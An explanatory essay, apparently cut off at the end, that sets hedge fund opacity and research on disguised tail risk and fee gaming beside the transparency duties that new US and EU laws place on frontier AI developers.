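An investor who saw the fund's positions would have spotted this strategy at once, but Lo shows that a manager can disguise it. His second hypothetical fund never sells an option. It buys more of a stock as the price falls and sells as the price rises, in amounts that reproduce the gains and losses of having sold a put. In one week, a stock drops from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund increases its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. A client who saw the trades would probably think the manager was a bargain hunter, especially if the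 fund did this in 500 stocks. Public filings would help even less with the first fund, because Form 13F leaves out options that a manager has sold.

Standard estimates of market exposure can also miss tail risk. In Lo's model, two funds have almost no correlation in ordinary times but share exposure to a rare catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1% and a variance ten times that of the funds' other returns, the funds' overall correlation is below 0.01, but it rises to about 0.9 during the catastrophe. Lo found a milder version in real data. From 1996 to 1999, an index of hedge funds that invested in emerging-market stocks gained only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 but lost 1.49% for each 1% fall.

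### How to copy a skilled manager's record

Capital Decimation Partners needed a lucky decade to look skilled. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) calculated how much luck an unskilled manager needs in general.

Suppose that a manager wants to beat government bills by *r* each year. The manager picks an event with probability *p* and sells options that each pay $1 if it happens. At a fair price, each option brings in *p* dollars. For every dollar in the fund the manager sells *c* options, and keeps enough money in bills to pay all the buyers:

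1 + *pc* = *c*, so *c* = 1/(1 − *p*).

If the event does not happen, the manager owes nothing and each dollar has become 1/(1 − *p*) dollars, plus the interest on the bills. To make this equal 1 + *r*, the manager needs an event with probability

*p* = *r*/(1 + *r*).

If the event happens, the option buyers take everything except the interest. Excluding interest, the expected value of the client's dollar is (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1, so the manager has added no value.

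To show an excess return of 4% a year, the manager needs a bet that has a 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%, chance of ruining the fund each year. The fund's chance of surviving ten years is 1.04⁻¹⁰, or about 68%, so about 676 of 1,000 managers who made this bet every year would have a perfect ten-year record.

That count assumes that the managers bet on unrelated events. If they all sold insurance against the same stock market crash, they would survive or fail together. After a calm decade, clients would see 1,000 perfect records and learn nothing by comparing them.

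The method works for uneven records too. If a skilled manager earns excess returns of *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, an unskilled one can match them all with a probability of at least

1 / [(1 + *r*₁)(1 + *r*₂)…].

The copyist does not need to know how the skilled manager earned the returns. The probability is "at least" this high because people tend to overpay for protection against a crash, which improves the seller's odds. Foster and Young point out that a manager who sincerely believes in a strategy like this will do clients as much harm as a con artist.

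### Why a longer record helps so little

The table shows the chance that a manager with no skill still has a perfect record.

| Excess return shown | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 91% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 4% a year | 82% | 68% | 46% | 31% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% | 6% |

At 4%, half of the unskilled managers fail within about 18 years, and 95% within about 76 years. Claims of modest returns are the hardest to check, because a manager can produce such returns with a very small annual risk of ruin.

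Suppose a client chooses among 100 skilled managers who never miss their target of 4% and 900 who are faking it. A client who picks at random has a 10% chance of choosing a skilled manager. After ten years, about 608 of the fakes still have perfect records, so picking at random among the managers with perfect records raises the chance to 14%. After twenty years it is only 20%.

Estimating the risk directly is no easier. Lo calculates that if a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

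This is a problem for Gervais and Strobl's theory that the best managers can choose secrecy because their returns will soon set them apart. The low-skill manager in the earlier illustration could sell options and match the best managers' 10-point lead in ten years out of eleven (a probability of 1/1.1), instead of one year in four. Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers need something besides their record to distinguish themselves, such as being more open about their strategies and risks. If so, secrecy has a drawback for the best managers as well as a benefit.

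### What fees add to the temptation

A manager who shares in profits but not in losses can earn a great deal from a bet that gains clients nothing. Foster and Young imagine a manager, Oz, who starts with $100 million and charges 2% of assets plus 20% of any profit above the yield on government bills. Oz sells options that have a 10% chance of paying out each year. In a year when they don't pay out, the fund returns 15.5%, of which clients keep 11.2%, and there is a 59% chance of five such years in a row. Allowing for the chance of a crash, Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million over the five years, compared with about $10 million for a manager who just bought the bills.

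The usual remedies are weaker than they look. Many funds have a high-water mark, so the manager earns no performance fee until the fund exceeds its previous peak. Oz's fund sets a new peak every year until it crashes, so the rule never costs Oz anything.

Making the manager wait for the performance fee also does less than one might expect. Suppose a manager with $100 million fakes 10% a year on top of a 5% bill yield and receives the 20% share only after ten years. The fund has a 38.6% chance of lasting that long, and the payment would then be $43.3 million, so the manager can expect about $16.7 million in addition to the annual fees. (Foster and Young's 2008 draft calls $43.3 million the expected payment, but that figure leaves out the chance of a crash.)

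Penalties seem more promising. Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund fails within ten years. An unskilled manager faking 4% a year has a 32.4% chance of losing the deposit, so the scheme stops being worthwhile if the total fee is below

$10 million × 0.324/0.676 = $4.8 million.

But a skilled manager could have made an extra $4.8 million by investing the $10 million privately at the same 4% excess return, and so would also need a fee of at least that much. Any deposit large enough to deter managers who fake skill also deters skilled managers.

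This result assumes that the unskilled manager cares only about expected earnings. A manager who feared ruin or valued a long career would be less tempted, although Foster and Young reply that such a manager could spread the risk by running several funds with different bets. Their theorem shows that managers could pass off hidden risk as skill, but it provides little evidence of how many try. A later version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that delayed bonuses and clawbacks won't end the gaming unless clients can also see managers' positions and strategies.

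Good returns also bring in new clients, whose money generates more fees. For the average hedge fund, this incentive is at least 1.4 times as large as the direct incentive from performance fees and the manager's own stake, according to *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, 2016).

Clients who invest in several funds pay performance fees on the ones that gain but get nothing back from the ones that lose. If one fund makes $10 million and another loses $6 million, the client's combined profit is $4 million, but a 20% fee on the first fund's gain takes $2 million, half of that profit. Bendavid, Birru and Rossi, in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, found a similar pattern across the industry over 22 years, with performance fees taking about 50% of combined profits instead of the usual contractual 20%. After all fees, clients kept 36 cents of each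 dollar their capital earned above the risk-free rate.

### How much tail risk do real funds carry?

Agarwal and Naik found in 2004 that the returns of many stock-focused hedge funds resembled those from selling puts on the S&P 500. Foster and Young caution that this does not prove the managers were doing it deliberately. A fund that bets on announced mergers, for example, can have similar returns without selling any options, because many deals may fail together when the market crashes.

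*Tail risk in hedge funds* (Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert, 2017) provides the most detailed measurements, covering 6,281 stock-focused funds from 1996 to 2012. For each 24-month period, it checks how many of a fund's two worst months were also among the stock market's two worst. The fund's score is the share that matched, multiplied by the ratio of the fund's average loss in its two worst months to the market's average loss in its own two worst. In 2007 and 2008, the market's two worst months were September and October 2008, with an average loss of 13.2%. A fund with the same two worst months and an average loss of 6.6% would score 0.5. If only one month had matched, with the same average loss, the fund would score 0.25.

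The average tail-risk score was 0.38, but the median was 0.12, so the risk was concentrated in a minority of funds. The researchers put all funds that scored zero in one group and divided the rest into five groups by score. After adjustment for the usual risks, the highest-scoring group earned 4.68 percentage points a year more than the zero-score group. In October 2008, it did 16.81 points worse than that group. The extra return is an average over the whole period, including that month, so clients who stayed invested throughout were paid for the risk.

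Investors may have earned less than these figures suggest, because the funds come from commercial databases, which often miss a failed fund's final losses. Agarwal and colleagues found that assuming a 1.61% loss after funds stopped reporting barely changed the result, but that is a very small loss for a fund that has collapsed.

Adding tail risk to the standard risk model lowered the average fund's alpha from 0.44% to 0.35% a month, so tail risk accounted for about a fifth of the apparent skill in this sample. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* (2018) reports a much larger effect. It compares funds with passive option strategies that have similar returns and finds almost no remaining skill. The difference suggests that estimates of skill depend heavily on which option-like risks researchers include.

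Tail risk was also higher at funds where the performance fee gave the manager more to gain, at funds that had done badly, at funds that used borrowed money, and at funds that locked up clients' money for longer. This is what one would expect from Foster and Young's argument, though managers who hold illiquid assets may need long lock-ups for legitimate reasons.

A fund's past score can also overstate its risk. By October 2008, funds had less tail risk than if they had kept their earlier stock holdings, and before the crisis they had bought more protective puts. Some managers apparently expected trouble, but the secretive funds that Kuzmina and colleagues studied still lost more than open ones that October.

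### Measures that are harder to manipulate

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, a paper written with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, proposed a replacement for the Sharpe ratio. For annual returns, the formula is

score = 1/(1 − ρ) × ln(average of *x*^(1 − ρ)),

where *x* is (1 + the fund's return)/(1 + the safe return) for each year, and ρ represents how much the client dislikes risk. The score is roughly the guaranteed return above the safe rate that would have satisfied the client equally well. Because large losses reduce it far more than equally large gains raise it, a manager with no useful information cannot expect to improve it by trading options at fair prices.

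With ρ set to 3, the fund that gained 5% for ten years and then lost 50% scores −8.6% a year. A client would have been about as well off with a guaranteed annual loss of 8.6% relative to government bills. The ordinary average was zero, so the new measure reflects the harm much better.

At the end of the tenth year, however, the same fund scored +4.9%. The formula uses only past returns, so it cannot account for a loss that has not yet happened. A manager who fakes 4% a year still has a 68% chance of a perfect score after a decade. The measure is "manipulation-proof" only in the sense that the manager cannot raise the *expected* score, because the rare terrible result outweighs the many good ones. A fund that has been lucky so far can still have a misleadingly high score.

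Statistical tests have the same difficulty. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Young, Foster and Stine, 2011) presents a test that works even if a manager has chosen trades to fool the usual ones. An unskilled manager has at most a 1-in-20 chance of growing a client's money to 20 times what the benchmark would have produced, so the test treats a result that good as fairly strong evidence of skill. But a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 4% a year would need 76 years to reach it. Young and colleagues report that their test has substantial power, but even stronger evidence requires more time or much higher returns.

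### When selling crash insurance is a legitimate service

Carrying tail risk can be a legitimate and sensible business. Pension funds and other investors want protection against crashes, and someone has to sell it. Lo compares this to catastrophe reinsurance, in which companies insure other insurers against hurricanes and earthquakes. Buyers usually pay more than their expected losses, so a patient seller with enough capital should profit over time. A client with a long horizon and no need to withdraw money during a crisis could sensibly accept occasional large losses in exchange for that profit.

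Reinsurers, though, know what they have insured and set aside capital to match. For the same defence to apply to a hedge fund, its clients would have to know which events would cause a large loss, how large it could be, and whether their other investments would fall at the same time. They would also need to know how much of the return came from insurance premiums. Those premiums do not justify the fees people pay for exceptional skill, because a client can cheaply hire someone to sell puts on the S&P 500.

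A manager could tell clients most of this without revealing any trading ideas. Lo's stated goal was to make hedge funds' risks transparent while protecting their strategies, and he suggests reporting losses under specific market conditions. For example, a fund might have a 5% chance of losing $10 million or more in any given week, but a 5% chance of losing $100 million or more in a week when stocks fall by at least 5%. A table like the one for Capital Decimation Partners' first trade would have made the risk clear to clients without showing rivals which options to sell.

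A manager can still hide risk from such reports by moving the bet to an event they do not cover. Foster and Young warn that it is extremely hard to design a risk measure that managers cannot get around with derivatives. Clients therefore need either enough access to ask about unusual positions or an independent party who can inspect them, and neither requires disclosing the positions to competitors.

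## What do the large hedge fund collapses show about opacity?

Secretive funds include Medallion, perhaps the most profitable fund ever run, and several large funds that collapsed, so both admirers and critics of secrecy have examples to cite. The table lists the three best-known collapses, along with two mutual funds that failed under much more extensive regulation.

| Failure | Legal status | Record beforehand | Who bore the loss |
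|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Capital Management (1998) | Hedge fund that reported to the futures regulator | About 40% a year in 1995 and 1996, just under 20% in 1997 | Its partners and investors |
| Madoff (2008) | Registered brokerage, and registered adviser from 2006 | Steady gains, with 16 losing months in 215 | Clients |
| Archegos (2021) | Family office, exempt from registering as an adviser | Capital grew from $500 million in 2012 to $9.8 billion in December 2020 | Its owner and its banks |
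| LJM Preservation and Growth (2018) | Mutual fund | Several years of mostly positive returns | Clients |
| Infinity Q Diversified Alpha (2021) | Mutual fund | Gains that the manager had partly invented | Clients |

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. The profit on each bet was small, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the end of 1997 its managers returned $2.7 billion to investors but apparently kept their positions as large as before, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consists of the heads of the main US financial agencies. By the end of August 1998 the fund had more than $125 billion in assets and only $2.3 billion in capital. Losing another 2% of its assets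 would have made it insolvent.

LTCM's lenders received balance sheets and income statements, which gave little idea of how risky or concentrated its positions were. About 75 firms lent to it against securities and about 50 traded derivatives with it, but each saw only its own dealings. They accepted this limited information because the partners were famous, the record was impressive and the business was profitable.

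The government knew somewhat more, because LTCM reported to the CFTC. Of the large hedge funds that did so, it had borrowed the most relative to its capital. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that regulators had focused on individual firms and markets and missed the connections between them.

In September, fourteen financial firms put $3.6 billion into LTCM in exchange for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks. LTCM had estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest trading partners $3 billion to $5 billion.

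If the lenders had known LTCM's total borrowing and largest concentrations, some would probably have lent less. But disclosure could not have corrected the managers' misjudgment of the risk. They had claimed that the fund was about as risky as an ordinary investment in the S&P 500, and some lenders' models may have produced similar estimates. The managers had spread their bets across many countries, but most depended on markets staying calm, so they lost money together when Russia defaulted.

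Publishing each position could have made the crisis worse. The fund was already struggling to sell because its positions were so large, and rivals who knew what it had to sell could have driven prices down further. Lenders and regulators needed totals, which would have been much less useful to rivals.

### Madoff

Bernard Madoff claimed to buy large US stocks and use options to limit losses, but he ran a Ponzi scheme, paying departing clients with other clients' money. Prosecutors put the losses at nearly $65 billion, according to The Washington Times (2009), but that figure includes profits Madoff had invented. Clients lost less than a third of that amount in cash.

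Madoff's firm was regulated throughout his fraud. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six serious complaints and conducted three examinations and two investigations, according to its inspector general (Kotz 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One complaint listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Another set of warnings came from a firm whose employees had worked out that the options exchanges were too small for the trades Madoff described.

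SEC staff never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In one examination, they drafted a request for trading data but never sent it because they decided that reading the reply would take too long. In another, a financial institution that Madoff said processed his trades replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, but nobody followed up. The SEC made Madoff register as an adviser in 2006, but its unit for examining advisers did not examine him afterward.

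The SEC's examinations of Madoff's firm may have left clients worse off than no examinations at all, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. Several private firms with no power to demand documents looked at the same warning signs and chose not to invest.

More disclosure would have helped only if someone outside the firm had checked it, since Madoff could have lied in the added disclosures too. Advisers must now name each fund's auditor on Form ADV, which might have raised suspicion because Madoff used a tiny accounting practice. However, several of the funds that sent him clients' money had large, reputable auditors of their own. The surest protection was to ask an independent custodian whether the securities existed, which would have revealed no trading ideas to rivals.

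### Archegos

Bill Hwang ran Tiger Asia, a hedge fund that pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. He returned his clients' money and continued as Archegos, a family office (a firm that invests one family's wealth). Archegos therefore had no outside clients to inform and did not have to file Form ADV or Form PF.

Archegos made its largest bets through swaps. In a typical swap, a bank buys shares and passes the gains and losses to the client, who puts down a deposit called margin. The bank legally owns the shares, so public filings did not show Archegos's stakes under its own name. By late March 2021, Archegos had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of capital. When some of its largest holdings fell, it could not pay what it owed. Its banks lost about $10 billion, according to *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management; profit slumps* (Neghaiwi, 2021).

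Credit Suisse lost the most, about $5.5 billion, despite having had ample warning. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank's directors commissioned, gives these details:

- In 2019 the bank cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from about 20% to 7.5%, after Archegos argued that another bank charged less.
- In August 2020 the bank's estimate of what it might lose in a default reached nearly $530 million, against a limit of $20 million.
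- Archegos also broke a separate limit based on a severe market crash. Staff switched to a milder scenario, and it broke the limit under that one too.
- In the two weeks before the default, the bank paid $2.4 billion of spare margin back to Archegos.

Archegos probably misled Credit Suisse about its positions elsewhere, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. But in December 2020 Archegos had told the bank that its five largest holdings were worth 175% of its capital, or about $17 billion. By February 2021 an analyst at Credit Suisse worried that other banks held the same positions and that a margin increase at one bank could force a sale at all of them.

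Public disclosure of large swap positions might have prevented some of the damage, because each bank would have seen how much the others had financed. It might also have led them all to ask for more margin at once, so that none had to fear losing the client. At Credit Suisse, that fear mattered more than the lack of information. When risk staff suggested asking for another $1 billion, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

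### Two failures in public view

Mutual funds must publish their holdings, value their shares daily, and have independent directors and auditors. LJM Preservation and Growth was a mutual fund that sold options on the S&P 500, much as Lo's hypothetical Capital Decimation Partners did. When markets became volatile in February 2018, it lost about 80% of its value in two days.

LJM published its holdings, including its options, so an expert could have estimated how much the fund would lose in a crash, but ordinary clients would have found that much harder. The SEC later accused the managers of misleading investors about the fund's stress tests and of taking more risk in late 2017 while saying that the risk was stable. A report of likely crash losses, of the kind Lo proposed, would have been more useful to ordinary clients than the list of holdings, if someone independent had checked it.

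Infinity Q Diversified Alpha held complicated swaps that had no market price. Its founder, James Velissaris, secretly altered the inputs to an outside company's pricing model, inflating the value of the fund and a related private fund by more than $1 billion. Outsiders could see the reported values but not his changes to the inputs, and the scheme lasted for years despite audits and daily valuations. It ended in February 2021, after SEC staff questioned how he was pricing the swaps, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud.

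### Medallion and the problem with picking winners

Medallion belongs to Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because under Foster and Young's formula an unskilled manager would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of faking the record before fees.

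Medallion is also the strongest example of secrecy protecting a valuable idea. It makes huge numbers of short-term trades based on statistical patterns, which rivals could exploit if they knew them. Renaissance has gone to court to stop former employees from using its methods. The fund has no need to advertise, and Bianchi and Drew's *Hedge Funds: Attrition, Biases and the Survivor Premium* names it as one of the successful funds missing from the databases.

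But Medallion's investors are mostly Renaissance employees, and the firm is a registered adviser that files Form 13F with the SEC. Medallion's record therefore supports keeping methods secret from competitors, but not keeping information from clients or the government.

Secrecy is not enough to produce returns like Medallion's, even at Renaissance. The firm also runs funds for outside investors, with the same culture of secrecy and many of the same advantages. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the largest outside fund lost about a fifth.

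People know about Medallion because it succeeded, so its returns are weak evidence of what a typical secretive fund earns. Suppose there are 1,000 secretive funds and 1,000 open ones, and alphas in both groups are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the secretive funds and 5 for the open ones. The best secretive fund will then have an alpha of about 32%, and the best open fund about 16%. The worst fund will almost certainly be secretive too, at about −32%.

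In this example, secrecy made no difference to the average, yet an admirer of secrecy could cite the best fund and a critic could cite the worst. The collapses are therefore weak evidence for the same reason that Medallion is. Judging how dangerous secretive funds are requires knowing how many there were and how many failed.

### How often hedge funds close, and how often they blow up

Bianchi and Drew found that an average of 8.67% of hedge funds disappeared from the TASS database each year between January 1994 and August 2001. They cite estimates of at most 3.6% a year for US mutual funds and 4.56% for British ones. At these rates, about 40% of hedge funds would last ten years, compared with at least 69% of US mutual funds.

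Most of the hedge funds that disappeared closed without collapsing. The typical one was a mediocre fund that shut because clients or managers lost interest. As a group, these funds had earned about 5% a year, against 15% for the survivors, and their returns were only slightly more volatile. However, some records stop before the worst losses, as LTCM's did, so these figures understate how many funds collapsed.

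Extreme borrowing was unusual as well. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets reported that, in filings the CFTC received in September 1998, most hedge funds had less than $2 of assets for each dollar of capital. At least ten funds with more than $100 million of capital had over $10, and LTCM had more than $25 even when measured against its January capital.

The higher closure rate among hedge funds does not show that opacity causes failure. Hedge funds take different risks from mutual funds, and a high-water mark can give a manager a reason to close a fund that has lost money and start another. The mutual fund estimates also cover different periods from the hedge fund estimates, and some funds that left TASS may have kept operating without reporting to it.

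The evidence on why funds fail is better. In *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues cite industry research that attributes half of hedge fund failures to operational risk, which covers fraud, weak controls and faulty systems. Their 2008 follow-up paper found that operational risk explained failure better than financial risk did, and that each made the other more dangerous. For example, a trader can more easily make a ruinous bet if nobody is checking.

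### What lenders and owners already knew in 2006

Form ADV is largely about operational risk. In the first of their two papers, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues used the filings from February 2006, when the SEC's short-lived registration rule took effect, to test whether the form contained anything investors did not already know.

The forms were matched to 2,299 funds in TASS. About 16% were "problem" funds, whose managers disclosed at least one legal or regulatory problem, ranging from a civil suit to a felony conviction. Hedge fund managers reported problems about as often as advisers overall, at 14.3% of the 879 management companies in the sample and 14.8% of all advisers who filed the form.

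The disclosures did contain useful information. Problem funds had lower average returns than other funds and were no less volatile. They also had far more conflicts of interest. Over 30% of them had arrangements in which a broker traded securities between its own customers and the fund manager's clients, compared with 2.3% of other funds.

Before the forms appeared, lenders and owners already seemed to know which funds were risky. Problem funds borrowed less on average, even excluding funds of hedge funds, which rarely borrow. Their ownership was more concentrated, perhaps because managers with a bad history had trouble finding partners. They also charged lower performance fees, as one would expect if clients wanted compensation for the extra risk.

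If clients had known about the problems and cared about them, a problem fund with good returns should have attracted less new money than a clean fund with the same returns. The researchers found no sign of this in clients' deposits and withdrawals, so clients either lacked the information or thought it unimportant.

Opponents of mandatory disclosure can fairly cite the finding about lenders and owners. If the people with the most at stake already investigate managers, a compulsory form repeats part of their work and adds to the fund's costs. But the researchers observed how much funds borrowed, not what lenders knew, which weakens the finding. Managers with legal trouble may have chosen to borrow less, and may have kept ownership to themselves for reasons unrelated to what potential partners had discovered. The main sample also left out funds that had already failed, because only those still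 operating in 2006 could file.

Even if lenders did know, that might not have protected anyone else. A bank can demand collateral and stop lending at short notice, while a client may have to wait months to withdraw. Lenders also have little reason to share what they learn. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues call their evidence mixed and conclude that disclosure could help smaller investors but may or may not help larger ones.

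Their test also measures only one possible benefit of disclosure, giving investors new information. It would not detect the better governance and more honest reporting that Honigsberg credits to disclosure rules in *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure Rules on Hedge Fund Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019).

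## What is the evidence that transparency rules handicap AI developers?

Economists have studied hedge fund disclosure through two decades of changing rules, but the first US law aimed at the most powerful AI models took effect only in January 2026. Most claims about how much such laws handicap developers are therefore still predictions. Judging those predictions requires knowing what developers must reveal and to whom.

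### The duties in December 2026

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. With each new model, these developers must publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments of each new model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

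Some information goes to the state in confidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists quarterly summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, and reports of serious safety incidents, due within 15 days. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the kind of information removed and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to reveal a model's design, training data or training methods.

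New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and requires large developers to name their main owners to the state and share the cost of running the scheme. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 that adds yearly outside audits from 2028, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

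Training data comes under separate rules. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI, regardless of their revenue, to publish a high-level summary of the data they used, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, give documentation to businesses that build on the model, and give technical documentation to regulators on request. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since August 2026. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 or later, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the duties on general-purpose models are unchanged.

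| Law | Status | Published | Given to government in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, model facts, risk summaries | Internal-use risks, serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois AI Safety Act | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus redacted audit reports | Much the same |
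| California AB 2013 | In force | High-level summary of training data | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Pending in Congress | Facts about training and testing, which regulators would specify | Not yet specified |

Congress has passed no equivalent federal law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, so the state laws may not last in their present form.

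### The handicap argument

In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that transparency rules burden start-ups more than large developers. Because the law can punish errors, a company must, in Perault's view, spend heavily to make sure its disclosures are accurate. A large developer can give the job to its existing lawyers, but a start-up may have none, so its engineers do the work instead of improving the product. If each state demands something different, the start-up has to do this repeatedly. Perault thinks the long-term result is "to increase concentration in AI markets".

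Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, makes a similar argument about AB 412, a California bill that would let copyright holders ask whether a developer had trained on their work. Developers would have to document every copyrighted work in their training data and answer each request within 30 days, or face damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Engine argues that start-ups cannot practically check the copyright status of everything in a large dataset, and that some would leave California or close.

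Developers also fear exposing trade secrets. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued in 2025 to block AB 2013. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that "hands competitors a roadmap" to its training methods. Engine notes that a House hearing on a similar federal proposal covered the danger of exposing proprietary information to foreign adversaries.

Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns that developers who are unsure of the Act's reach could postpone or withhold features in Europe. A separate version of a model for one region is often too expensive to run, so a European rule can also change what a developer offers everywhere.

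These concerns are strongest in combination. A start-up with little computing power might have only one advantage, an unusually good mix of training data. If a detailed disclosure law made it publish the mix, a larger rival with more chips could copy it within weeks, and a developer abroad could read the disclosure without publishing anything in return. The start-up would also have paid lawyers to comply with the law. A patent might offer little protection, as with a hedge fund's trading idea.

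Perault also argues that some disclosure laws violate the First Amendment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California requirement that companies assess the risks their products posed to children, and it held that the Constitution can limit mandatory disclosures even when they are made only to the government. The constitutional question is whether the state may compel speech, so a ruling either way would not show whether a disclosure law handicaps developers.

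### What supporters of disclosure reply

Anthropic, one of the largest developers, backed SB 53 and proposed a transparency law covering only the biggest companies. TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, told reporters that it supports federal transparency rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that transparency should not be framed as an "additional burden" because people need it before they will trust AI. Representative Don Beyer, lead co-sponsor of the federal transparency bill, says its supporters don't want developers "giving away their secret sauce".

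Transparency rules also have support beyond companies and the groups that usually favour regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

Support from a large developer is limited evidence that disclosure is cheap. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law added little to its costs and required rivals to publish one too. If Perault is right that fixed costs favour big companies, a big company might welcome a law that imposes them. Andreessen Horowitz also has an interest, since it invests in start-ups.

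The design of SB 53 is a better answer to Perault than the list of its supporters. A start-up that adapts someone else's model is not a frontier developer, because the law counts only developers that used, or intend to use, the required computing power themselves. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish only the short list of basic facts. Perault proposes a fact sheet with each model's release date, languages, terms of use and performance on standard tests. Except for the test results, California already requires something close to this from the smaller frontier developers.

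The objection about small firms is therefore weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It is stronger against AB 2013 and would be much stronger against AB 412, because both concern training data and apply to far smaller companies.

The objection about foreign rivals also depends on whom the law covers. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, and the EU's duties apply to any developer that places a model on the European market. A Chinese developer that sells there has the same duties as an American one. Enforcing those duties against a foreign developer is harder, especially if it has no local staff and releases a model for anyone to download. The handicap comes from this difference in enforcement, so it could exist even if the law treats foreign and American developers alike.

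### What rivals have learned so far

The early AB 2013 disclosures contain little that a competitor could use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how developers complied. OpenAI wrote that it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, in which it acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted works and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, but none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

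A summary too vague to help a novelist find out whether a developer trained on her book is also too vague to help a rival reproduce the dataset. The disclosures that xAI's competitors have made under AB 2013 would not show a rival how to do so. xAI could reply that a court might later require more detail, and that a company should not have to rely on lenient enforcement to protect its secrets.

The vagueness is partly a result of the argument that transparency rules handicap developers. Shen and colleagues traced the bill through the legislature and found that, as opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, lawmakers reduced the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Lawmakers also let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

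Lawmakers made similar changes to SB 53. They dropped mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also moved assessments of internal-use risks from public disclosure to confidential reports. These reports inform the government without exposing the information to competitors, much as Form PF does for hedge funds.

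More detailed rules could expose real secrets. Shen and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, but do not release the training data. Little is known about which data made DeepSeek's R1 model so good at mathematics and coding. Developers who give away a finished model but withhold its data presumably think the data is worth guarding, though fear of copyright suits could also explain the secrecy.

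Disclosure can also harm developers by exposing them to lawsuits, even if rivals learn nothing from it. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may be giving evidence to the authors' lawyers. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the federal bill seemed to be more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. Such litigation would leave the developer worse off, but if a court finds that the use was illegal, part of what the developer loses is an advantage it was never entitled to, like the returns a hedge fund can no longer report once it has to value its assets honestly.

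### Three reasons data disclosure may fail

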